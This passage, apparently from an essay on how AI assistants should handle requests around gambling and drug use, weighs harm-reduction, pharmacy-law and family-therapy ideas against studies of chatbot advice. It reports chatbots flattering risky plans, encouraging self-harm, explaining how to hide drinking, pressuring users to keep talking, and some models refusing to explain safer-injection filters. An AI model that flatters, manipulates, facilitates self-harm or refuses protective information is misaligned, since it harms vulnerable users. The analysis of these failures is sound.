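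The comparison is weaker as a guide to what the assistant should do next. McLaughlin's prescription set the correct rate, so anyone could calculate that he was going too fast, but no prescription sets how many Fridays are too many for Dana. The pharmacist could telephone a doctor with authority over the next refill, while the assistant can only raise the matter with Dana. Most importantly, Hooks was supplying the addictive drug itself, and nobody would argue that it also had to stop selling McLaughlin unrelated goods such as shampoo. *Hooks* therefore supports paying attention to the pattern, and perhaps asking about it, much more than it supports withholding a playlist.

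### Five principles and a better last reply

Translated from pharmacies to chatbots, the legal argument yields five principles:

1. Refuse the outputs that carry an acute risk, such as instructions for taking more or advice on a dangerous combination, but not the whole subject.
2. Make the information accurate, and include the signs of an overdose.
3. Warn without scolding, and say where to find help.
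4. Keep only the data needed for immediate safety.
5. Be open about the system's limits, including that it is an AI.

If ChatGPT had applied them to Nelson's last question, it would still have warned him, but it would have refused to name an amount. It would have explained that the two drugs strengthen each other's effects, and that his nausea might mean his nervous system was slowing down and he needed medical attention. It would have given him the number for poison control and told him that it could not assess his condition.

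This is a much better answer, but it leaves out whether Nelson has been drinking and whether anyone is with him. A peer-support worker would probably have started with those questions. He was at home, with his mother in the house. Telling him to wake her and call for medical help immediately would have required no pharmacology, and it might have helped him more than the explanation of how the drugs interact.

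### Remembering without watching

The fourth principle comes from an argument about privacy. People who use illegal drugs often avoid clinics because they don't want to be lectured or have their drug use recorded. They may go to a chatbot because it seems to do neither. If its developer responds to lawsuits by logging every drug conversation in case it needs the logs to defend itself, the chatbot also keeps a record of their drug use, which gives them a reason to stop asking.

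The records can also cause legal trouble. In 2023 GoodRx, an American company that offers discounts on medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' prescription data with Facebook and Google. Because that complaint concerned disclosure to advertisers, it is a good reason not to pass Dana's gambling history to a betting company, but it gives little reason for her own assistant to forget it.

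Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) recommends that developers study risks in aggregate instead of tracking individuals. Aggregate figures could help a developer discover that its model goes wrong in long conversations about sedatives, but they would not have given ChatGPT the information that this user had survived an emergency two weeks earlier.

Keeping little information about users conflicts with noticing patterns in their behavior. *Hooks* depended on months of refill records, and a strict reading of the fourth principle would delete an assistant's equivalent. The conflict disappears within one conversation, where the user has just said everything the assistant needs. Across conversations, the most defensible arrangement is a memory that the user has chosen to switch on, can read and can correct, and that the assistant uses for the user's protection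 as well as for convenience. The assistant will then miss some patterns, but a defender of harm reduction should accept this because a user who fears being watched will hide them anyway.

### Is a playlist information?

The legal argument is that a chatbot may give information, such as warnings, overdose signs, safer practices and referrals, but may not facilitate drug use by helping someone find a dealer, make a drug or evade the police, or by promoting drug use. The Petrie-Flom Center similarly distinguishes questions asked for safety from questions asked to make drug use possible. It compares this distinction to the position of doctors, who may counsel patients about illegal drugs but may not prescribe them.

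The distinction works fairly well for questions about drugs, but a playlist fits neither category because it doesn't inform the user about risk or supply anything they need to take the drug. The same is true of lighting and breakfast. People drew the distinction for doctors and needle exchanges, which rarely have to decide whether to help with such things.

Help with planning a weekend can make a risky activity safer or help bring it about, depending on what the plan contains. If a user says that he'll be taking drugs on Saturday and asks the assistant to arrange for a sober friend, a lift home and a clear Sunday, the plan consists almost entirely of precautions. If he hasn't decided, and the assistant proposes Saturday, finds a venue and drafts the invitations, it has organised the occasion. A single calendar entry may do both, which makes the two kinds of help hard to separate.

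The distinction is even less clear when an assistant acts for its user. The legal argument relies on *Conant v. Walters*, a 2002 federal appeals case that protected doctors' recommendations of marijuana to patients as speech. That reasoning is harder to apply to an assistant that orders Dana's dinner, because it isn't telling her anything.

Harm reduction's own test is whether the occasion would be more dangerous with the assistant's help or without it, which is more useful than the distinction between information and facilitation. Help arranging for a sober friend to be present clearly makes the occasion safer. A playlist usually makes no difference, so harm reduction gives the assistant no particular reason to provide one and no reason to refuse. The case for helping with such requests has to rest on a separate argument, that adults may choose their own music.

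### When praise borrows the vocabulary

ChatGPT praised Nelson for "good harm reduction instincts" when he was planning to take more of a drug next time. A critic could say the view leads to responses like this, since an assistant that never disapproves will eventually congratulate people on anything.

Harm-reduction workers have a good reply, which is that being non-judgemental means withholding a verdict on the person, and "You're doing this right" is a flattering verdict. Joshua White, who founded the psychedelic support line Fireside Project, told Virdi that validation can be part of harm reduction but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human has a sense of which situation he is in.

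Comparing Nelson's plan with the previous occasion also shows how the language of harm reduction was misused. A harm-reduction worker could have supported his plan to take the drug on its own while objecting to the larger amount. When a reply uses this language, a reader can ask which harm it reduces, and compared with what. A reply that only helps the user have a better time isn't harm reduction.

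Praise from an assistant isn't always a bad sign. In tests reported in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4o called looking for harm-reduction information "a smart and empowering step". That is a little gushing, but it encourages the user to find out about the dangers and the services available. ChatGPT praised Nelson in very similar words for intending to take more. A filter for warm language would treat the two replies alike, so a developer has to check what the assistant is praising.

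### How good the advice is

None of this helps much if the model gets the facts wrong. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,160 questions that people who use drugs might ask. Most were yes-or-no questions about safety, 372 asked for a quantity or a time, and 150 asked about the risk of combining two substances.

No model reached 90% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions using only its own knowledge. Most errors were on the side of caution. When GPT-4.1 answered yes, it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 22% of the questions whose correct answer was yes. One medical model answered no to nearly everything. The best models reached about 95% when given passages from harm-reduction sources.

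The models did much worse on quantities, with accuracy often below 60% even when the researchers allowed a margin of error. They usually overstated the risk of combinations, but sometimes badly understated it. One model described a pairing as low-risk under medical supervision, although the reference source labelled it dangerous. Giving the models sources removed the severe underestimates but increased the number of mild ones.

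"Correct" here means in agreement with four harm-reduction sources. GPT-4o-mini, one of the eleven models tested, extracted most of the questions and answers from those sources. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The results still support the first of the five principles, because these models were least reliable on amounts and combinations, where a wrong answer can kill.

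Choo and colleagues, a team that included addiction specialists in Australia, ran a smaller test in July 2025. They gave four chatbots twelve prompts about a filter that lowers the risk of infection for people who inject crushed tablets, and about where to get one locally. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 18%, partly because both refused to explain how to use the filter. DeepSeek R1 also discouraged filters as unsafe, which is the opposite of what the specialists advise and can put people who will inject anyway at greater risk.

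These models are all old now, and current ones probably get the facts right more often. But neither study covers long conversations. Choo and colleagues asked no follow-up questions, and HRIPBench scores one answer at a time, while the failures in Nelson's logs built up over hours. Nobody tested peripheral help either, for example by checking whether a model asks if the user is alone. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 paper on addiction care, reports no known study of language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools in that field.

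Defenders of harm reduction argue against refusing because, they say, users whom a chatbot turns away will go to worse sources. That is a sensible guess, but they concede that no published study has followed such users to find out where they go or how they fare.

### Safer gambling for Dana

Harm-reduction advice for gambling provides the benchmark that Dana's case lacked in the comparison with *Hooks*. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's 2021 guidelines suggest betting no more than 1% of monthly household income before tax, on no more than four days a month. For a household that earns $3,000 a month, that is $30. Dana gambles every Friday, so she reaches the four-day limit in most months and exceeds it in months with five Fridays. If gambling is the reason she missed her rent, she is also far over the spending limit.

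The assistant can protect her most by offering help she hasn't asked for. It can offer to schedule the rent payment for the day her wages arrive, before Friday, and to show her how to set a deposit limit on the betting site while she is calm. Both steps make the gambling less dangerous without requiring her to stop.

The assistant should also help with her four requests, in ways that protect her where possible. It can give the calendar block an end time and make the playlist exactly as long, so the music stops when the session is due to end. It can schedule dinner for a planned break and suggest that she eat away from the screen. The Saturday routine can stay as it is, though it would be useful to add ten minutes for checking her bank balance. If she turns down all of these suggestions, the assistant should still make the playlist and order the food, because harm reduction doesn't make help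 conditional on accepting safety measures.

The weekly block is the exception because it is the request most like a refill. If Dana misses the rent again, the assistant should stop renewing the block automatically and ask her, on a weekday when she isn't already playing, whether she wants to keep it. It should also mention self-exclusion, which has betting sites refuse her bets for a period she chooses. Sullivan's pharmacist would have phoned the doctor at that point, but no one has that authority over how Dana spends her Fridays, so the decision is hers.

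## The view that the harm lies in keeping the user company

On the relationship view, an assistant that declines all four of Dana's requests could do her more harm than one that grants them. The first assistant might chat with her until three in the morning, cheer when she wins, console her when she loses and tell her it will be there next Friday. The second might make the playlist, block the evening, plan her Saturday, order the food and say nothing more.

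An assistant can keep a user company for as long as the user likes, and it seldom disapproves. If it is there every time, offers the next thing unasked and leaves the user with less reason to talk to people who might object, it has become a companion to the activity, and the particular songs it chose hardly matter. Besides drug advice, much of what ChatGPT gave Sam Nelson was this kind of company.

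Therapists who treat addiction and anxiety have worried about the same thing in families for decades, and have run trials on what relatives should do instead. There is less evidence on AI assistants, and it is more recent.

### Enabling and accommodation

Enabling means making it easier or more rewarding for a relative to go on drinking or using drugs, usually without intending to. Wendy's excuses for Tim are a typical case. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel, 1999) defines enabling more narrowly, as inadvertent reinforcement of drinking. A reinforcer is anything that follows a behaviour and makes it more likely to recur, so a pleasant evening with his wife can reinforce a man's drinking if it regularly follows the whiskey.

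In anxiety, obsessive-compulsive and eating disorders, the related term is family accommodation, which means that relatives change their own behaviour to spare the person distress. For example, a father lies beside his anxious daughter every night until she falls asleep. A mother wipes the door handles again because her son is afraid of germs. The parents of a girl with an eating disorder cook her a separate meal and stop mentioning food at the table. The help brings immediate relief, but the children never find out that they could have coped without it, so they keep needing it.

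Dana's requests resemble both. The Saturday routine softens a consequence of gambling, as Wendy's excuses soften the consequences of Tim's drinking. The food delivery removes a discomfort that would otherwise make her get up.

### Rewarding the sober evening

Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) is a programme for relatives of people who refuse treatment for drinking or drug use. The therapist works only with the relative, who learns to reward sobriety, withhold rewards while the person is drinking or using drugs, and recognise when the person might accept help.

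Meyers, Roozen and Smith (2011), in *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, describe a husband who loves watching television or playing cards with his wife after dinner, but has usually been drinking by then. The therapist first discusses the risk of domestic violence with the wife and teaches her a kind way to talk to her husband. Then, at breakfast, she tells him that she enjoys their evenings and wants to support his sobriety, but will join him only when he hasn't been drinking. She has to leave the room politely every time he starts to drink.

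The wife's company was a problem because it reliably followed her husband's drinking, even though television is as harmless as a playlist and she never poured him a drink. The remedy changes when he gets her company and need not reduce how much he gets, since he can have it every night if he stays sober. This is one of the closest ideas in clinical practice to a theory of peripheral help.

CRAFT's developers prefer rewards because punishment has a poor record with addiction. Miller and colleagues repeat a saying among clinicians that "if punishment worked, there would be no alcoholics." They also describe a study in which people in treatment did better if they had access to a club where they could enjoy themselves without alcohol.

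### Three ways to advise a family

In *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems*, Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999) tested CRAFT against two better-known approaches. They randomly assigned 130 people, each worried about a problem drinker who was unwilling to get treatment, to one of the three kinds of counselling. All three followed a manual and involved twelve hours of contact. The researchers interviewed the participants over the following year and completed 94% of the interviews.

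| Counselling | What the relative did | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Learned to change how they responded at home | 64% |
| Johnson Institute intervention | Prepared a family meeting to confront the drinker | 30% |
| Al-Anon facilitation | Received encouragement to join a twelve-step group for relatives | 13% |

Three-quarters of the families who held the confrontation got the drinker into treatment, but 70% of families decided not to hold it.

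The comparison with Al-Anon is a little unfair, because Al-Anon exists mainly to help the relatives themselves, and by that standard all three approaches did about equally well. Meyers had also helped develop CRAFT. Entering treatment also doesn't necessarily mean drinking less.

Ordinary clinics have had less success. In the Danish study *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, eighteen public treatment centres offered CRAFT to 249 relatives. After three months, 29% of those who received it in person, alone or in a group, reported that the drinker had entered treatment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because three months is much shorter than a year and only 60% of the relatives took part in the follow-up. *Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support*, an interview study with parents, reports that the rate ranges from about 20% to 86%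 across all studies.

CRAFT therefore seems to help many families, though less dependably than the first trial suggested. None of these results isolates the effect of withdrawing company during drinking. Relatives in the programme learn to do this, but they also learn to communicate better, look after themselves and have a treatment place ready, and any of these might account for the success.

### Treating a child through the parents

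The best comparison for accommodation is a trial of a programme called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions). In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 anxious children, aged 7 to 14, to two groups. In one group, therapists trained the parents and never treated the children directly. In the other, the children received cognitive-behavioural therapy, the standard talking treatment, and the parents received no treatment.

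*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes what parents do in SPACE. They learn to acknowledge the child's fear while expressing confidence that the child can handle it. They choose one accommodation to reduce, tell the child about the plan in a letter, and stick to it despite protests. When that works, they choose another.

Lebowitz and colleagues found that training the parents worked no worse than treating the child. About 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder afterwards, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*. So a therapist can help a child considerably by changing only what the adults around her do.

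But accommodation fell further in the SPACE group without a clearly larger improvement in anxiety, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from reducing accommodation. The analogy with gambling is also loose, because a child's fear tends to fade once she has faced what she fears, while a late dinner won't make Dana enjoy gambling any less.

### When "enabling" becomes an excuse to leave

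People have used the idea of enabling to justify abandoning someone. A family stops answering the phone or changes the locks, and tells itself that anything kinder would only prolong the addiction. Allies in Recovery's *Al-Anon versus CRAFT* criticises Al-Anon for teaching that nothing can be done until the person hits bottom. Allies in Recovery promotes CRAFT, so it is not neutral, and many Al-Anon members would say that they still love the person they step back from. The criticism still has force, because some people die before they hit bottom.

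CRAFT's defenders reply that following it falls far short of abandonment. The wife in the example gives up one shared pleasure on the nights her husband drinks, and is as warm as ever the next morning. Archer (2020) notes that the approach avoids both Al-Anon's acceptance of powerlessness and the Johnson intervention's ultimatums. According to The Carlat Report's *Introducing CRAFT*, therapists also help relatives plan for their own safety and decide when to separate and when to reunite.

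This is a good reply for most families, but it doesn't cover cases where company makes the user safer. A man left alone with a few beers in front of the television is probably fine, but a teenager who has taken a sedative may stop breathing. An assistant that followed the wife's example and stopped replying as soon as Nelson was intoxicated would have put him in more danger. The assistant should have dropped the music and the jokes, kept answering questions about symptoms, and pressed him to get another person into the room.

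Authority is another difficulty. The wife may spend her evenings as she likes, but a developer that trained its assistant to be friendlier on days when customers behaved well would be conditioning adults without their agreement. Meyers and colleagues accept that a relative may sometimes carry out the plan without announcing it, but an assistant should never do so. Openness may even help. In *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, a further analysis of the Danish trial, the odds that a drinker entered treatment were about twice as high if the relative had told him about the programme, though families who talk openly may differ in other ways.

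An assistant should therefore adopt only part of CRAFT. It should not withhold kindness to change how a user behaves, but it can avoid offering company or approval that the user didn't ask for.

### Warmth and validation

If approval is the danger, making an assistant more approving should make its answers worse. Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested this in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* by changing the system prompt. With a model's help, they wrote 80 messages in which an invented user described an unhealthy habit and asked for support with it. Twenty messages covered each of four topics: work and study stress, body image and eating disorders, loneliness, and substance use.

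Six models answered every message under three conditions: no system prompt; a prompt to be supportive, empathetic and friendly; and a prompt to make the user feel deeply accepted and to "strongly validate the user's feelings". A seventh model, GPT-4o, scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on six qualities, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand.

| Average score, out of 2 | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
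|---|---|---|---|
| Does not endorse or assist harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The supportive prompt made the replies more empathetic without significantly reducing safety. The strongly validating prompt added no further empathy and lowered every other score, with the largest drop in suggestions of human help.

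Safety declined on all four topics, especially loneliness and substance use. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next became much less safe under the validating prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe on every topic, except for a modest decline for Claude on loneliness. Training can therefore evidently prevent most of the decline that occurs when a model is asked to be warm.

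The relationship view predicts some of the failures. One user wanted encouragement to extend a run of days without speaking to anyone. Several models praised this as strength or independence, and one proposed 30 or 40 days as the next goal. Another user, who was drinking alone, asked how to hide the bottles from family, and several models explained how. In both cases, the assistant helped keep away the people most likely to object.

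The researchers designed the messages to draw out such replies, so the scores don't measure how often the models give them in ordinary use. They also tested one message at a time, so the experiment could not detect influence that builds up over weeks, as a companion's presumably would.

### Logs from users who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, in long exchanges that encouraged false beliefs. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 behaviours and used a model to label every message. They also labelled a sample themselves, and their labels agreed with the model's about 78% of the time.

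More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). All 19 users expressed romantic or friendly affection for the chatbot. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. After a chatbot implied that it was conscious, the conversation continued more than 50% longer.

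The affectionate messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the affection and also talked for longer. It isn't possible to tell which from the logs. The logs also don't show how common such spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. Most of the delusions were about conscious machines or scientific breakthroughs, which makes these cases very different from Dana's Fridays.

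The logs provide better evidence on whether a constant companion looks out for the user. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases, and in about 10% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Whether contact protects people depends on what the assistant does when something goes wrong, and these chatbots were unreliable. This weakens one possible defense of ChatGPT's "keep texting away", that staying in contact protects the user.

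### What flattery does to people

Experiments can supply the comparison group that the logs lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. On everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed it about 48% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

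The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disapproved of their conduct. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

"Dependence" is a strong word for this, since the experiment measured a stated intention after one conversation. The comparison model also criticised people, so some of the difference may be an effect of criticism. A separate experiment, which varied the tone of the replies, is more useful for designing an assistant. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to people's judgments of their own conduct, but endorsing what they had done did. Lalwani and Salam's results point the same way, and together the two studies suggest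 that an assistant can be friendly to Dana without approving of what she does on Fridays.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral model for comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it twelve times over three weeks about personal matters, including neglected sleep and unhealthy ways of coping.

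After three weeks, users of the flattering assistant were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. This counts against the strongest version of the relationship view, in which the assistant replaces time with other people, at least over that period.

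Some evidence supports a subtler version of this view. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with an assistant and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those the assistant had flattered felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. So Dana might see her friends as often as before but never mention the rent, because she has already had a sympathetic conversation about it. The effect was small, and nobody has tested whether it keeps gamblers or drinkers from confiding in anyone.

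Offering users a choice of assistant probably won't solve this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

The evidence on dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the version of the chatbot people received had no significant effect. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent, but this may only be because lonely people use chatbots more. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Someone in that position may turn to a chatbot because they are isolated, and having it may lead them to put off doing anything about the isolation.

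### What the view asks of an assistant

The first request is that assistants invite users to continue less often. When the playlist is done, the assistant should stop without offering to plan next week's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of assistants' conduct, counts it as a hook when a model leaves a thread open for next time or invites the user back for no particular task. The qualification about tasks is sensible, because an invitation like "Tell me if the pain gets worse" is for the user's benefit.

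Companies have a commercial reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps that put emotional pressure on users who try to say goodbye. A general assistant can have a milder form of this fault if its developer rewards it for long conversations.

The assistant also shouldn't promise that it will always be there, and developers have begun to measure this habit. "I'm always here for you" implies to a person in the middle of a binge that they don't need to call anyone else, even though it sounds kind. It is also untrue; OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of ChatGPT that Nelson was talking to.

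Finally, the assistant should point to other people, and a specific question usually does this better than a telephone number at the end of a message. Asking "Does anyone know you've missed the rent?" may prompt Dana to think of someone. If there is nobody, it may still be worth suggesting contact with a stranger. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

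An isolated user may lose something if the assistant becomes more reserved, though none of this requires coldness.

### What it means for Dana's Fridays

The assistant can meet all four of Dana's requests. The clinical parallel is a stronger objection to the food delivery than to the other three. A single delivery matters little, but the assistant shouldn't offer to set up recurring deliveries.

The assistant's conduct during the session matters more. If Dana writes at midnight that she is losing, the assistant should answer whatever she asks without cheering her on or consoling her into another round. If she asks it to follow the game with her, it should decline and say plainly that it would rather not keep her company while she bets. It can still help with anything else that night, and if she sounds desperate, it should stay in the conversation and help her reach someone.

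When she first mentions the rent, the assistant should ask whether anyone else knows. If she names a friend, it can suggest telling that friend before Friday, or offer to help her plan an evening with them instead. If she says it's none of the assistant's business, it should make the playlist and drop the subject.

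## Does surrounding help make the activity more frequent or more dangerous?

The four views disagree partly because they make different assumptions about cause and effect. Suppose Dana would gamble as often and lose as much without the playlist, the calendar block, the Saturday routine and the delivered dinner. Then refusing to help with them achieves nothing, as defenders of the request-by-request view claim. But if the calendar block brings her back on a Friday she would otherwise have skipped, the assistant has helped cost her money, whether or not it counts as complicit.

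No published experiment seems to have had an assistant give this kind of help to some people and withhold it from others. The nearest evidence comes from psychology, pharmacology and economics, and the answer varies considerably across the four kinds of help.

### Scheduling

*Implementation Intentions*, by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, reviews health research in which people carried out their good intentions only 53% of the time. An implementation intention is a plan that narrows the gap between intention and action by fixing when, where and how to act. Someone who wants to exercise more might decide that if it is five o'clock on Monday, she will jog home from work.

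Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. At 0.65, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people with only the goal. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

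A plan makes people quicker to notice the chosen moment, and they then begin more or less automatically. It also helps them get past what Gollwitzer and Sheeran call second thoughts at the critical moment. Those second thoughts are a nuisance for the jogger, but they may be Dana's best protection on a Friday evening. Plans can also make people more persistent. When researchers had people try to visit an offline website, those with a plan kept trying more often than those with only the goal.

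This suggests that a weekly block could be deepening help, but there are three reasons to doubt that the effect is anywhere near 0.65.

Psychologists have mostly tested plans for goals people wanted to achieve. *A cluster randomised controlled trial of implementation intentions to reduce smoking initiation* reports that only six of the original 94 studies concerned health-risk behaviour, and none concerned smoking. Researchers who study risky behaviour generally use plans to reduce it. *How can implementation intentions be used to modify gambling behavior?* gives the example of a gambler who plans to remind himself of his likely losses whenever someone invites him to a casino.

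Plans also add little when there is no obstacle to overcome. Dana already gambles every Friday and has no trouble remembering to. A block would probably matter more to someone who gambles occasionally and is unsure about it.

Finally, a calendar entry isn't quite an implementation intention. In one experiment, people agreed to do arithmetic tasks every Wednesday morning for four weeks, and all of them chose a time. Some wrote that they would do the tasks at that time, while others wrote that if it was that time, then they would do them. Those who used the if-then wording started much closer to their chosen time. Dana's block looks more like the plain statement, although an alert at eight o'clock would make up for some of the difference.

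A study of drinking comes closer to the harmful case. Merrill, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Protective behavioral strategies and planned drinking relate to high intensity drinking*, surveyed 203 young adults by phone for 28 days and recorded 2,467 drinking days. Participants said beforehand whether they planned to drink that day. On planned days, the odds of very heavy rather than moderate drinking were about seven times as high as on unplanned days. Participants also reported 38% more bad consequences on planned days, such as injuries and memory loss, after the researchers allowed for how much they drank.

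Precautions such as eating first or setting a limit did not weaken the link between planning and harm. This counts against the idea that an assistant can make a planned drinking session safe by adding a few sensible steps. However, people took fewer precautions when they planned to drink very heavily, which is when they most needed them.

The figures don't show that planning caused the drinking. People plan to drink on the days of parties, and "I intend to drink today" can express a desire to drink as much as a plan. *From Daily Attitudes to Alcohol-Related Harm* likewise reports that, unsurprisingly, people drank more on days when their intentions were stronger than usual. Participants in the study by Merrill and colleagues who planned a larger share of their drinking days did not, on average, drink more heavily or suffer more harm, as we would expect them to if planning itself were the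 main cause.

The evidence for plans is stronger when the plan is to stop. Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that plans helped people abandon failing courses of action. An assistant that turns Dana's vague wish to finish by eleven into "if it is eleven, then I log off" uses the technique for the purpose researchers have tested, provided she really wants to stop by then.

### Music and lighting

Two small laboratory studies tested something close to Dana's first request. In *An Empirical Investigation of Music and Gambling Behaviour* (2007), Dixon, Trigg and Griffiths had 60 people play virtual roulette with fast music, slow music or no music. Fast music made them bet more quickly but did not make them stake more on each bet. Spenwyn, Barrett and Griffiths later added coloured light in a pilot study of 56 people, who bet fastest with both fast music and red light.

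Speed matters because the casino expects to keep a fixed share of every bet, about 2.7% on a European roulette wheel. Someone who places sixty $5 bets an hour will lose about $8 on average, and someone who places eighty will lose nearly $11. If the playlist speeds Dana up, it could cost her money without making her more reckless. But these were short laboratory sessions, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts through an evening at home. Choosing slower songs is an obvious and free precaution.

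For drugs, the evidence that music changes the experience is stronger than the evidence that it changes what people do. In *The hidden therapist*, Kaelen, Giribaldi and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 patients who had taken psilocybin, a hallucinogen, as a treatment for severe depression. Each patient had two sessions a week apart, in which they lay down wearing eyeshades and listened to a playlist while two therapists sat beside the bed. Seventeen said the music intensified the experience in a way they welcomed, and ten said it calmed them. Ten reported unwelcome effects, including fear, sadness and a feeling of being manipulated.

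Four people then read the interviews and rated how well each patient had responded to the music. Higher ratings were correlated with a larger fall in depression a week after treatment (the correlation for liking the music was 0.60). Patients' own ratings of the strength of the drug's effects were not related to the fall.

This evidence for the effect of music is weaker than it looks, because every patient had music and there was no silent session for comparison. The interviews also took place a week after the second session, when the researchers measured depression again, so patients who had begun to feel better may have remembered the music more fondly.

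In *Psychedelic Therapy and the Role of Music*, Rowe, Hurzeler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 papers from ten studies, with 330 participants in all. They concluded that music amplifies emotion under psychedelics but that its precise contribution is still unclear. Some of the studies compared music with silence. In a placebo-controlled experiment with LSD, twelve volunteers rated their mental imagery as no more vivid with music than without it, although scans showed a change in how parts of the brain worked together.

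These researchers mostly measured emotions, brain activity and symptoms, so their work can't show whether a better soundtrack makes anyone take a drug again. It does give some reason to worry about Sam Nelson's playlist, because if music amplifies whatever a person is feeling, it can make a frightening session worse.

### Familiar surroundings and tolerance

Surroundings can also affect whether a person survives. People who use heroin regularly develop tolerance, so a given amount affects them less and less. Part of this tolerance is learned, because the usual room and routine come to trigger a bodily response that counteracts the drug in advance. In an unfamiliar place this response can fail, and an amount the person has survived many times may stop their breathing.

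The psychologist Shepard Siegel and his colleagues tested the idea on rats in 1982. They gave each rat heroin 15 times in one setting, and sugar solution on other days in a different setting. They then gave every rat a larger dose of heroin, some in the heroin setting and some in the sugar setting. According to Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance*, 32% of the rats tested in the heroin setting died, compared with 64% of those tested in the sugar setting. Both groups had received the same heroin on the same schedule, so the difference came from the setting. Other researchers later got similar results with alcohol and with a sedative.

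Nobody could run this experiment on people. The best human evidence, which Siegel and Ramos describe in *Applying Laboratory Research*, comes from a hospital in Barcelona. Of 54 patients who had overdosed on heroin, 28 had taken it somewhere unusual for them. Another 22 patients had recently taken heroin but came to the hospital for something else, and all of them had taken it in their usual place.

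*Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death* (Gerevich, Bácskai and colleagues, 2005) reports the case of a man in Budapest who had promised his wife that they would both stop using heroin. He broke the promise, took his usual amount in a public toilet instead of at home with her, and died. Others who had bought from the same dealer that day came to no harm. The case fits the theory well, but he was also alone. Someone who hides his drug use may hurry, and he has nobody there to call for help.

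Siegel (2016) argues in *The heroin overdose mystery* that lives would be saved if people who use heroin knew about this risk. An assistant can easily give such a warning, and it is clearly protective.

The research's implications for a playlist are less clear. Rats can learn to associate morphine with a light and sound signal, so a person might learn to associate a drug with the songs that always accompany it. Familiar music could then help the body prepare for the drug, but it could also make the person want it. Siegel and Ramos quote Lawrence Kolb, an American government physician who treated addicts in the 1920s. Most of his patients who had abstained for months felt no desire for drugs until they saw someone else take them, or met other addicts in situations they used to enjoy. A song might have the same effect on someone who is trying to stop.

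A familiar setting may therefore make one occasion less dangerous and the next one more likely. Nobody knows how large either effect is for a playlist, and an assistant would be foolish to treat familiar songs as a safety measure. There is also little reason to connect this research with Nelson's death, since he died in his own bedroom.

### Recovery plans and risk compensation

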